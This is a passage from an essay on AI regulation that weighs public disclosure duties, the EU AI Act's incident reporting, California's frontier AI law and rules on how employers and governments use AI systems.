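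There is little evidence that either has an effect. New York's law is the best-studied rule on uses, and it mostly shows that a duty to publish achieves little when employers decide whether it applies to them. Publicity has worked elsewhere. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research in which injuries at American mines fell after operators had to disclose their safety records in financial filings, and another case in which AI companies narrowed the gaps in their systems' error rates after outsiders published an audit. In both cases, someone measured a specific failure and publicly named the company. The AI Act only partly follows this model, because developers of high-risk systems will have to report serious incidents to the authorities but not to the public. American securities filings are public, but in about half of the incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues matched with them, the company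 never disclosed that type of risk.

California's frontier AI law has been in force for less than a year, and a published safety plan is weak evidence that a model is safe. The case for the law, much like the case for guarding against biological weapons, rests on the size of the harm it is meant to prevent. That is a reasonable basis for asking a handful of companies to test their models and report what goes wrong, which costs little compared with training a model.

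For unfair or badly chosen systems, rules on uses are the better choice, provided that inspectors can find out who is using which system. A public register of the systems that employers and government offices use would have answered the question that the researchers in New York could not. For fraud and sexual deepfakes, neither approach is enough on its own, and the most promising rules apply to businesses that wrongdoers need, such as banks, card companies and app stores.
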